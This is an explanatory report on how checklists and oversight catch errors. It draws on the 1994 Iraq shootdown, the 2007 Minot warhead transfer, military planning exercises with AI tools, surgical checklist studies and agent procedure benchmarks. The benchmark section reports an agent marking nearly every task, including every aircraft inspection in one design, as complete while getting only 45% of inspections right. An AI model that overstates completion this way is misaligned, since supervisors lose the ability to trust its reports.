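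Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both camps. They distinguish reliability, meaning each part does its job, from safety, which depends on how the parts work together. The distinction matters for what happened over Iraq because several people there did roughly what their own units expected of them.

### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition closed northern Iraq to Iraqi aircraft to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling the area shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes what each safeguard did that morning.

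The first was the daily flight order, which gave every crew a list of who would be flying and when. The Army's helicopter schedules were uncertain, so the order had "as required" in place of their times. The F-15 pilots did not know that any helicopters were in the area.

Another rule barred other aircraft from the area each day until fighters had searched it with radar, but the two Black Hawks had already gone in. Crews and controllers were generally unsure how far the airspace rules applied to helicopters. The rule was meant to protect friendly aircraft, but it probably made the helicopters look more suspicious because it gave the fighter pilots good reason to expect no other aircraft there.

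An Air Force radar plane, the AWACS, should have cleared up the confusion. Its controllers knew that the helicopters had set off eastward, and its equipment was picking up signals that identified them as friendly. The fighter pilots twice reported unknown contacts, but nobody on the AWACS told them about the Black Hawks. One controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the area, another handled aircraft inside it, and two senior officers supervised. The controllers did not clearly understand their duties towards the helicopters and did not regard them as an integral part of the air operation. The commander of the AWACS crew had flown once in three months and was not currently qualified.

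The fighters also carried equipment that sends a coded query to another aircraft and displays the reply. The lead pilot got a friendly reply for about a second, which he later attributed to a fault, and then no reply. The Air Force's accident board partly blamed the helicopters for using the wrong code. GAO disagreed because, with the settings the pilots described, the fighters should have received a reply regardless of the code. No one has established why they didn't. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely used the same code there and that no one had told them it was wrong. The helicopter crews could not correct the fighter pilots' mistake because their radios were on a different frequency.

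The only remaining check was for the pilots to identify the helicopters by sight. The lead pilot flew past once and looked for three or four seconds, at a speed and distance that made him unlikely to see their markings. He took them for Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks where a Hind carries weapons, and neither fighter pilot had received adequate recent training in telling aircraft apart. The lead pilot asked his wingman, a more senior officer and an instructor, to confirm. The wingman looked for two or three seconds from farther away, could not identify the helicopters and did not tell the lead pilot. "We should have taken another pass," he told investigators, "but at the time, I was comfortable with the decision."

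One more officer could have stopped the attack. The Airborne Command Element, who represented the air commander aboard the AWACS, had authority over the fighters. Pilots had to report to him when they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, but these pilots did not. Although he overheard the exchange, he was thinking about a possible Iraqi trap and did not expect them to fire so soon.

The fighter pilots had plenty of time. The helicopters were slow and threatened nobody, and one officer estimated that the fighters could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the area. The task force's commander suspected that the pilots hurried out of rivalry, since two F-16s were due ten to fifteen minutes behind them. Before this accident, units had flown more than 50,000 hours in the operation without a major one. An official who worked on the later disciplinary investigations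 counted over 130 separate mistakes that contributed to the accident.

Scott Snook, an Army officer and organizational scholar, gave the most influential explanation in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He called it practical drift, the slow departure of daily practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for days when units depend closely on one another. On most days the units hardly interact, so some of the rules seem like wasted effort, and each unit adapts them to its own work. Nothing goes wrong, and newcomers learn the adapted rules as normal practice. Each unit still assumes that the others follow the original rules. When the units do have to depend on one another, they no longer act as the others expect.

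The helicopters' code and the blank in the flight order both fit this account well. The blank was convenient for a detachment with uncertain schedules and did no harm until a fighter pilot relied on it. If Snook is right, the 50,000 safe hours partly reflected how rarely anyone had needed the safeguards. But drift does not explain everything. Officials told GAO that the F-15 pilots had a discipline problem at the time, and their commanders had repeated the rule to report intercepts only a week earlier.

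Procedures can also outlast their purpose. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about a gun drill with a step that nobody can explain until a First World War veteran recognises that the soldier is holding horses that are no longer there. The story may be a legend, but it illustrates a real problem with judging a headquarters by how faithfully it follows its SOPs.

### Six warheads from Minot

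In 2007 the Air Force was moving old cruise missiles from Minot, in North Dakota, to Barksdale, in Louisiana. Technicians were supposed to replace each nuclear warhead with an inert payload before the flight. On 30 August a B-52 carried twelve missiles, and six of them still had their warheads. Senator Carl Levin complained that nobody "even missed them, for over 36 hours", according to UPI's *Lack of focus on U.S. nukes 'extreme'* (2008).

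The error began as a clerical one. The missiles hung in racks of six, and the munitions squadron decided to swap one of the two racks in its plan for another whose parts would expire sooner. Technicians prepared the replacement and one schedule was updated, but the slides that the shop chiefs used daily still listed the original rack, whose missiles still carried nuclear warheads. In *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads*, the Air Force's own inquiry, Raaberg found that supervisors came to planning meetings with blank notebooks and relied on slides made by a very junior airman. By the following week the wrong rack was on the wing's approved schedule too, though the report is inconsistent about what the printed version showed.

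From there the rack passed every check at Minot.

| Check | What people should have done | Why the error passed |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling meetings | Compare the planned moves with the work completed | Supervisors used the old slides and signed a cover sheet without reviewing the full schedule |
| Signs on the racks | Mark every rack that held inert payloads | The nuclear rack had no sign, and nobody reacted to its absence |
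| Opening the shelter | Shine a torch into a small window on every missile before doing anything else | The team had the rack out in 22 minutes, too little time to check all five racks inside |
| Towing | Confirm the payload again before hitching up the trailer | The driver did not look |
| Munitions control | Look up the rack's status before allowing the move | The controller said he had no training in this, and did not look |
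| Handover at the aircraft | Have the crew chief confirm the payloads | The handover took place without the check |
| Preflight inspection | Have the navigator check all twelve missiles | The navigator checked one, on the wing with the inert payloads |

The official reviews differ on how many checks there were. *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, includes the crew chief's check, but Raaberg's account does not. The crew that attached the racks to the bomber was required to confirm that each missile was in its safe setting, but not to check the payload.

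Most of these people skipped their check because they believed the missiles were harmless. One tow driver told investigators he had been sure his rack was ready for the flight. He was right about his own rack, but the one his colleague was towing was not ready. If four independent checkers each miss one error in a hundred, all four will miss the same error once in a hundred million times. But if all four stop looking whenever the schedule lists a load as inert, they will all miss the error when the schedule is wrong, so four checks are worth little more than one.

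The Defense Science Board found practical drift, though it did not use the term. Checking a shelter properly takes about 45 minutes, so crews had begun to hitch up the trailer while the check was still going on. Minot had once marked inert racks with several placards and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 it was using a sheet of paper. Crews handling bomber weapons had stopped signing for them by serial number at each handover, although crews handling warheads for land-based missiles still did. Some airmen did not think "verify" on their checklist required them to look at the missile. Each change saved time, and nobody above wing level had properly reviewed them.

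Inspections did not reveal how far practice had moved from procedure. Minot's bomber wing had passed most of its nuclear inspections since 1996. In June 2007 a two-person handling crew failed an unannounced test on opening a shelter and checking missiles. One of the two was on the team that opened the shelter in August. Raaberg called this failure the only "sliver" of a trend he could find. Units knew when the big inspections were coming and chose their best people for them, so he suggested that the Air Force consider more unannounced ones.

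Minot and Barksdale each had a safeguard that was weak at the other base. Minot had trained its own bomber crews to check every payload, and Raaberg believed they would have found the warheads. But the crew that day came from Barksdale, where the wing had sent fewer people than Minot did and some navigators thought a spot check was enough. Barksdale's maintenance staff kept a single disciplined schedule, which Raaberg thought would have exposed the original mix-up. An inspector who visited only one of the bases could reasonably have concluded that somebody there would catch the error.

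The two reviews also weigh blame differently. Raaberg concentrates on people who failed to do their jobs and recommends that commanders consider disciplinary action. The Defense Science Board puts more weight on a decade of declining Pentagon attention to nuclear work. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management's *Phase I Report* supports the second view, since it also describes a shipment of missile parts mistakenly sent to Taiwan in 2006. Both explanations can be true, because people are more likely to skip a check when their superiors no longer seem to care about it.

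### The checks that did catch something

Five munitions airmen discovered the Minot error when they went to unload the bomber at Barksdale at about 8:30 that evening, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*. They too expected a routine job, and they had no better information than the people at Minot. But following the procedure put them in front of the missiles, where the warheads were visible, and one of the airmen noticed that something was wrong.

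The woman who ran the maintenance bay at Minot had nearly stopped the move the day before. She told a supervisor in the handling section that the rack had never been through her shop. The supervisor phoned the leader of the tow team, who told him he was reading the wrong schedule. He then checked another schedule and the notes on a whiteboard, and both matched what the tow team leader had said. The whiteboard notes matched because a colleague had copied them from a meeting that used the faulty slides. The supervisor never called back the woman from the maintenance bay, and Raaberg had no doubt that she would have halted the operation if he had.

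One witness had independent knowledge of the rack because preparing racks was her job. She was the best check in the chain, but no checklist mentioned her. When her account conflicted with several records that shared a source, the supervisor went with the records.

An officer also once used his authority to stop an attack over Iraq. About a week before the shootdown, a pair of F-15s prepared to attack an Iraqi aircraft. The officer serving as Airborne Command Element had worked out that it was outside the closed area, and he suspected a trap. He told the pilots to stop, but they did not answer. After several attempts he ordered them back to their patrol or to base, and they went. That evening several F-15 pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player", but his superiors backed him. The officer on duty on 14 April held the same post and powers, but he waited, and the pilots fired before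 he had decided what to do.

These cases suggest that the written parts of the system matter less than military doctrine assumes. Minot had checklists, the task force over Iraq had rules, and both had officers with the power to stop the work, yet the safeguards failed. People caught errors when they had first-hand contact with the thing in question, knew enough about neighbouring jobs to notice when something was not as expected, and could interrupt without much fear of the consequences. Carrier crews maintained these conditions through practice, whereas the Barksdale bomber crew had never touched a real cruise missile of the kind they were carrying.

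These failures don't show that an agent would have done worse. Minot's tracking software still listed the rack as nuclear while it was on its way to the aircraft, and the AWACS was receiving the helicopters' friendly signals. An agent that checked the software before every move, and could hold the trailer until a person had resolved the conflict, might well have prevented the flight. Software compares lists more reliably than tired people do, and an agent would not have become bored or assumed that the tow team had already looked.

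If the agent also tracked each rack through the shop, the bay's chief might lose her first-hand knowledge, like the lieutenant who no longer reads the bridge report. The remedies after both failures suggest how to replace such knowledge. The Air Force gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters and had white stripes painted on the helicopters' rotor blades. Raaberg proposed a radiation check on every missile that left the storage area. The detector's reading would not have depended on the schedule or on what the tow team believed.

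## What happened when military staffs planned with AI?

Since 2025, American military staffs have planned with language models in war games, software trials and at least one large field exercise. Most published accounts come from participants or military press offices, but they are still the most direct evidence of whether a trained staff notices when the software is wrong.

### A brigade at Fort Polk

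In April 2026 the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division went to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting units fight a resident opposing force. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the exercise for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The brigade used AI tools in much of the military decision-making process (MDMP) and produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. The captains say most brigades take much longer there. A time of 23 hours would be ordinary by the lower of Marshall's two estimates for a full planning cycle, and very fast by the higher.

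When the division's order arrived, one AI tool extracted its tasks, limits and deadlines. The staff checked the results before sending the battalions a warning order, which gives early notice of a mission. Another tool drafted parts of the mission analysis. The lead plans officer worked out the concept at the map with the commander and the operations officer, without asking AI for options. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, he put on a headset and talked through a complex defence for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order.

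The captains saw the tools produce wrong unit designations and inverted phase lines (map lines that units use to coordinate movement). The tools also invented names for control measures (boundaries and other markings that govern where units may move or fire) and gave travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains write that any one of these errors could have led soldiers to fire on their own side or miss a link-up. The section chiefs caught the errors because they "refused to treat AI output as validated", and the captains credit training and discipline rather than luck.

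This is the best direct evidence that a military staff can catch an AI tool's errors. The section chiefs were well placed to catch them because the staff had worked out the plan before the software wrote it down. An officer who has just heard the plan described at the map has a good chance of noticing that the draft reverses two phase lines, and anyone with the division's order can look up a suspicious name.

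All the errors the captains listed were visible in the draft. A task that the tool failed to extract from the division's order would be harder to notice, because the draft would still look complete. To catch the omission, someone would also have to read the original order, and the captains do not say whether anyone routinely did.

They are also assessing their own unit, and Lajeunesse was its innovation officer. They do not say how many errors people caught, and nobody has counted the ones people missed. Some of those might have come to light at the brigade's rehearsal, where the commander was still refining the plan on 15 April, according to the caption of Veasley's (2026) photograph, *U.S. Army Col. Richard Bell, commander the of 3rd Mobile Brigade*. A rehearsal exposed the missing order of march at Hohenfels, but no account records whether this one exposed anything similar.

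In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), the commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, says the brigade did not use AI to develop courses of action because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The captains say it was because deciding where to take risks is the commander's job. Better models could remove Bell's objection but not the captains'. Bell also says the brigade sent out a warning order in under half an hour, while the captains say within an hour.

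Bell makes a good case that the tools left more time for checking. The battalions finished their orders 72 hours ahead, which let them build every planned obstacle, rehearse and then add more. Their defence held through three simulated chemical attacks and an attempted breach by robots. The staff also had more time to war-game. The executive officer used an AI tool to write awkward questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. This use of AI is fairly safe because a bad question wastes only a minute of the meeting.

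The brigade's intelligence section handled much more information. In ten days it received more than 25,000 spot reports, short messages about what drones or soldiers have seen, and Bell says AI processed all of them. One person reading around the clock would have had about 35 seconds for each. Neither Bell nor the captains say how accurate the processing was, and its accuracy can't be inferred from the section chiefs' care with a few orders.

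The captains acknowledge that their tools ran on unclassified, connected networks that nobody was attacking. In DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026), Bell said that soldiers "still have to be able to fight without it".

### Two games at the Army War College

A team at the US Army War College had more trouble with an AI-generated plan. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game set in the Pacific, held on 18 July 2025 for officers studying how to run an army headquarters for a whole region. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of problems in earlier experiments, the organisers at first discouraged the team from using it, but the players turned to it as soon as they were allowed.

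Donovan proposed a plan that looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised they lacked the resources for it. Even then, one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team changed its plan late, and Wilcox and Metcalf believe it nearly lost the game because of the delay.

Wilcox and Metcalf blame anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or without looking for any. The player's remark fits automation bias well. But a team can also anchor on a flawed plan from a confident colonel, and they do not describe a team that got the same plan from a person, so the game cannot show how much of the delay came from using a machine. The players also found the flaw themselves.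 Losing half an hour would have done much less harm in a 23-hour planning cycle.

In a game on 1 July, newly trained Army strategists used Donovan, an AI tool, while planning a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. They left Taiwan out of their proposals, and Donovan's output did not mention it either. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and said students had tended to forget Taiwan since it dropped out of the news. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot reason about situations without precedent.

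The game does not support a conclusion that broad. A link between Taiwan and a crisis with China is not unprecedented, and GPT-4o could have discussed it if anyone had asked. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so the model had the same incomplete material as the students, which made it a poor second check on their work. The facilitator could see the gap because of experience with earlier classes.

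The same game also provides evidence against strong anchoring. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation, so they could reject its advice when they disagreed.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Wilcox had also taken a position before the games. Modern War Institute's *NeoCentaur*, which he co-wrote in May 2025, warned that without proper implementation AI models would "suppress novelty and diminish initiative". The model is also old now. In a later test, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, commercial models showed the strategic knowledge that the college expects in its oral examination, but not the judgement. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found Donovan weak at calculation and at reasoning about terrain and distance, and this narrower finding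 from the college agrees with Bell's.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force has tried to measure the quality of AI-generated plans in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each experiment, programmers spend two weeks with battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them with targets. The programmers build AI tools, and the battle managers try them in simulated fights. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each of the three DASH experiments in 2025 dealt with one of them.

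| Experiment | Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Find possible actions, from strikes to refuelling | Baseline run | Seven times faster, with three times as many valid solutions and errors "on par" with human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds, with accuracy similar to that of humans |
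| DASH 3, September 2025 | Develop courses of action | 48% viable, in about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, in under a minute |

The DASH 1 figures come from Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. A staff of Americans and Canadians played one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

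Officials described the quality of the DASH 2 plans differently. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software was about as accurate as humans. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), said that some of the machine's plans would not have worked and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. The two descriptions are compatible because human planners also make mistakes.

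Similar error rates can come from different patterns of error. According to the U.S. Department of War, about 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. One fault therefore caused about two thirds of the tool's bad recommendations. Such a fault is easier to fix than the scattered mistakes of a tired crew, but until someone finds it, it can spoil many plans in the same way, and comparing those plans with one another will not reveal it.

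The AI tools also produced far more output than anyone could check. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reported that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 solutions per problem would be wrong. The tools ranked their solutions so that a battle manager could concentrate on the first few. But then the software rejects most of the solutions, and nobody knows whether a better plan was ranked 200th.

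DASH 3, which included American, Canadian and British operators, produced the strongest result for the machines. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the official account, reports that fewer than half of the human plans were viable, while only 3% of the best tool's plans failed. These results suggest that an unaided staff is not a safe baseline. It would be strange for an Air Force to reject the tool because of those failures and go back to a crew that failed more than half the time.

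The comparison put the humans at a disadvantage, however. The programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. The operators also had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing material and work with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The 97% was the best tool's score, and neither account gives scores for the others. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and developing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

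The company behind the best tool had cleaned and reformatted all the briefing data, including the spreadsheets, before the test began. This was sensible, but it means people had already done some of the careful reading. In the invented brigade, if the person preparing the bridge data missed the old date on the report, nobody after them would be likely to notice it.

DASH 3 hardly tested for the kind of error that General Claude had described in DASH 2. Because of limits in the simulation, people added weather by hand as events such as airfield closures. A tool could therefore have scored 97% without accounting for the way clouds block an infrared sensor. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, but a plan with no invented facts can still ignore the weather.

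The published DASH figures measure the quality of the tools' recommendations and the speed of the work. They do not show how many bad recommendations battle managers accepted or rejected, although General Claude's safeguard depends on people being good at catching them.

### Who could catch the errors

The officers at Fort Polk had a plan before the software wrote it up, whereas the War College team got its first plan from Donovan. This probably mattered, because people can compare a draft with what they meant to say, while a team that starts with the software's plan has nothing of its own to compare it with. But the errors also differed in kind. The section chiefs could check a phase line or a unit's name against an existing document. To find the flaw in Donovan's plan, the players had to work out what the whole operation would need. Even a staff that wrote its own concept might miss an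 error like that in a software draft.

The people checking also differed in expertise. Each section chief at Fort Polk reviewed work in a field he or she knew well. Some DASH operators had to judge options they knew little about, including one airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. After DASH 2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, and that the tool was valuable because it suggested options he would not have considered. He is probably right about its value, but battle managers are also least able to spot a bad option in the areas where they most need suggestions. A space officer could help, if the crew has one and the officer has time to check the options.

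The Fort Polk staff had hours to review a draft, while DASH operators had an hour for a whole set of problems. The section chiefs were also using new tools during a demanding evaluation, when people tend to be careful. One rotation cannot show whether they would read a draft as closely after 99 good ones. Laboratory studies of automation bias have examined that question more directly.

To measure how well a staff catches errors, exercise organisers could put known errors, including missing tasks, into some of the AI drafts and count how many the staff finds before the order goes out. They could also have a second staff write its orders without AI, then compare how many serious errors reached the battalions from each staff. This would not be expensive at a training centre that already employs people to watch headquarters work. No such count has been published for any of the exercises described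 here.

### Allied exercises and longer chains of steps

At Dynamic Front 26, an exercise with NATO partners in Europe, the US Army used its own AI tools to assess thousands of simulated threats and targets a day. Officials said they needed the tools because the data was "beyond the human scope" (Defense Daily, *Army Worked With ‘In-House’ AI Tools At European Exercise*, 2026). If that is right, people can check only a sample of the results.

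Other exercises have used AI to criticise or test human plans. The Pentagon is developing Thunderforge, in which several agents examine a war plan from different angles and point out weaknesses. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that US Indo-Pacific Command intended to use it in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, and beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* described a first trial of some functions in a tabletop exercise that June. Neither article reports how many real flaws the agents found. In a November 2025 exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College, student staffs used AI to produce the enemy's reactions. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes the students meeting to check those reactions.

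An AI critic can add a check without removing an existing one, as long as the staff does not treat a lack of objections as approval. The critic still needs information that the planners lack, or it may miss the same things they do, as Donovan did with Taiwan.

In May 2026 the Air Force connected several AI tools in an experiment called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), one tool identified objects in the incoming data, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third generated courses of action. Different companies built the tools, and government software passed data between them. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier.

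Battle managers ran the simulations, but it is unclear from Ohlund's description whether anyone had to confirm what an object was before the next tool chose a weapon for it. Over northern Iraq, the lead pilot decided to attack because he believed the helicopters were Iraqi. A chain of tools can go wrong in the same way, by misidentifying an object and then producing a well-made plan to attack it. A person who sees only the finished courses of action would have little reason to recheck the identification.

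The Air Force was still analysing the MASH data when DefenseScoop reported on the experiment. In July 2026 the Air Force held another DASH and asked companies to automate recommendations about targets as well as courses of action, according to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed partway through the scenario. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the tools freed operators' attention but gives no error rates, although officials had released some information on errors for all three experiments in 2025.

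No published account of these exercises describes an agent that carried a plan through several steps without human review between them. Breaking Defense called the DASH 1 tools "agentic", but that experiment dealt with only one of the Air Force's 52 decisions. At Fort Polk, officers chose each tool's tasks and validated its drafts. The evidence that staffs catch AI errors therefore comes from people who were still doing much of the planning themselves. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that getting Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

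## Do checklists and procedures still catch errors when an agent completes the steps?

In the exercises, officers ran the procedure themselves and used AI for parts of the writing and calculation. An agent can also take over the procedure, reading the checklist, looking up each item and marking it complete. How well the checklist still catches errors then depends on how it caught them when people completed the steps.

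### How a checklist works

Airline crews use challenge-and-response checklists. The pilots first set up the aircraft, largely from memory, and then go through the list together. One pilot reads out an item, such as "flaps" (the movable panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed). The other looks at the flap indicator and answers with the setting, such as "five", rather than "checked". The first pilot compares the answer with the setting they planned. If the settings differ, the pilots find out why before they take off.

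The exchange makes the crew pause when they might otherwise rush. The printed list reminds them of anything a radio call made them forget. One pilot also has to state a value that the other can compare with the plan, so at least one of them looks at a setting that both had taken for granted.

A crew can go through every item on the checklist and still lose that last protection. A pilot who answers "checked" from habit completes the item without looking at anything, as some airmen did at Minot.

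### Two studies of surgery

Hospitals have some of the best evidence on whether checklists change outcomes, and it is mixed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item list at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. They confirmed the patient's identity and the operation, introduced themselves by name and role, and discussed what might go wrong. The study compared 3,733 patients before the list was introduced with 3,955 after. The share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

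Part of the gain is easy to explain, because teams gave antibiotics at the right time to 83% of the patients who should have had them, up from 56% before the checklist. But one hospital was already carrying out all six measured safety steps for 94% of its patients. That figure hardly moved, yet the hospital's complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings may have helped there, or people may have taken more care because they knew about the study. The study can't separate these explanations because it compared each hospital with its own past, and the checklist came with training, a visit from the researchers and a report on the hospital's weak points.

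*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found almost no effect when a whole province adopted checklists. Ontario's health ministry had told hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. The researchers compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and that of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and chance could explain both differences. The data were consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The checklist may have helped a little, but it did not come close to halving deaths.

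Ontario's patients had less to gain, since their risk of death was already about half that of patients in the earlier study and three in five went home the same day. Their lower risk cannot fully explain the result, because deaths also did not fall significantly among emergency patients, more than 4% of whom died.

How the hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. Ontario required no formal team training, although most hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Hospitals reported their own compliance, and after June 2010 the provincial figure never fell below 98%. In the eight-hospital study, teams carried out all six measured steps for only 57% of patients even after the checklist came in. The two figures measure different things, but the 98% seems to reflect completed forms more than completed checks. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports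 similar doubts from Leape, a Harvard researcher who wrote the editorial accompanying the Ontario study.

Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. This is limited evidence that completing the checklist prevents deaths, because staff may skip it most often in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

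Nobody observed how operating room staff in Ontario used the checklist, so poor use is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. If it is correct, staff can complete a compulsory checklist almost every time without making patients noticeably safer.

### A movement checklist with an agent

Suppose the invented brigade's checklist for moving its tanks includes the item "bridge will carry the heaviest vehicle". When people complete the checklist, the movement officer reads out the item and the engineer has to answer with a weight limit. To find the limit, the engineer opens the report, and may notice its date or remember that the river flooded last month. The movement officer then compares the limit with the weight of a tank.

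An agent with the same checklist searches the files and finds the old report, which gives the bridge's limit as 80 tonnes. A tank weighs just under 70 tonnes, so the agent ticks the box. It has completed every step and reported its work accurately, but the tick is wrong because the report is wrong and the agent knew nothing else about the bridge.

| Function of the checklist | Two officers | An agent that looks up the data and ticks the box |
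|---|---|---|
| Pause | Both stop other work to go through the list | Lost, because the agent finishes in seconds and no person stops |
| Memory | The list reminds them of every item | Kept, if the agent works through every item |
| Statement and confirmation | The engineer states a limit and the movement officer compares it with a tank's weight | Lost, because one agent supplies the answer and accepts it |
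| Outside knowledge | The engineer may remember the flood | Lost, unless someone has put it in the files |
| Record | Two signatures | Kept, often with more detail |

When an agent completes a checklist, the record may well improve, because the agent can note the file name and search time beside each tick. But the checklist no longer gives people a reason to open the file themselves.

Dividing the work differently would preserve more of these functions. The agent could fetch the report and leave the engineer to enter the limit and the date of the survey. Or the agent could issue the challenges, asking the engineer for the limit, the source and the date, and refusing to go on to the next item without them. The engineer would still have to pause and answer from the evidence, and the software would make sure that nobody skipped a line, even at four in the morning. However, the staff would save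 much less time.

### How reliably agents follow procedures

In the bridge example, the agent at least works through the list correctly. Agents often fail to do that in tests, though their scores are rising quickly.

Amazon researchers built a test from business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods and inspecting aircraft. On the first version, two agent designs had average success rates of 27% and 48% (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025, *SOP-Bench*). Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) then enlarged the test to 2,411 tasks and ran newer models on it. Claude 4 Opus had the highest average success rate, 72%, although it marked practically every task complete.

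The software around a model greatly affected its accuracy. In one design, Claude 4 Opus marked every aircraft inspection complete but got only 45% of them right. In another, which had it write out its reasoning between steps, it got 97% right. A supervisor who saw only the completed inspections could not have told the two designs apart. Newer models were not always more accurate. Claude 4.5 Opus averaged 68% in the design where its predecessor had reached 72%, which is another reason to retest agents after an update.

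All these models are now old. Wizwand's *Instruction-following and procedural reasoning on SOP-Bench*, a leaderboard, lists five scores of 85% to 100% from April 2026. All are multiples of five, so they may come from as few as 20 tasks, but 72% is probably no longer the highest score. Even a perfect score would not settle the matter of the bridge, because the simulated tools in SOP-Bench return correct data and the test therefore does not measure whether an agent would question an outdated report.

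The tau-bench tests, from the AI company Sierra, give an agent a customer-service job and a written policy. The agent must refuse requests that break the policy, while other requests require it to change the customer's records correctly (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best text-based models of late 2025 scored about 85% on the older versions, which are set in an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

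A newer version, set in a bank, is much harder. It spreads the rules over 698 documents, and an average task draws on about 19 of them. An agent that skips a step or takes steps in the wrong order fails the task. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, the best model passed 25.5% of tasks on the first attempt in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking*, an independent testing firm's leaderboard, with 51.3%.

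When Sierra gave the relevant documents directly to the agents it tested in March, the best score was still only about 40%. Applying the rules therefore accounted for more of the difficulty than finding them. Sierra also had each model attempt every task four times, and GPT-5.5 succeeded all four times on only 20.6% of tasks. For a unit that runs the same checklist every week, that figure matters more than the first-attempt score.

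Agents get similar results in office work with strict rules. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) describes one task in which an agent must prepare a folder for outside auditors and mark two computer faults as resolved without closing them. An agent that closes them scores zero for the whole task, however good the folder is. In July, Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks but completed only 51% of the tasks. It still leads Artificial Analysis' live leaderboard, *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, with 51.1%, even with GPT-6.2 models now listed.

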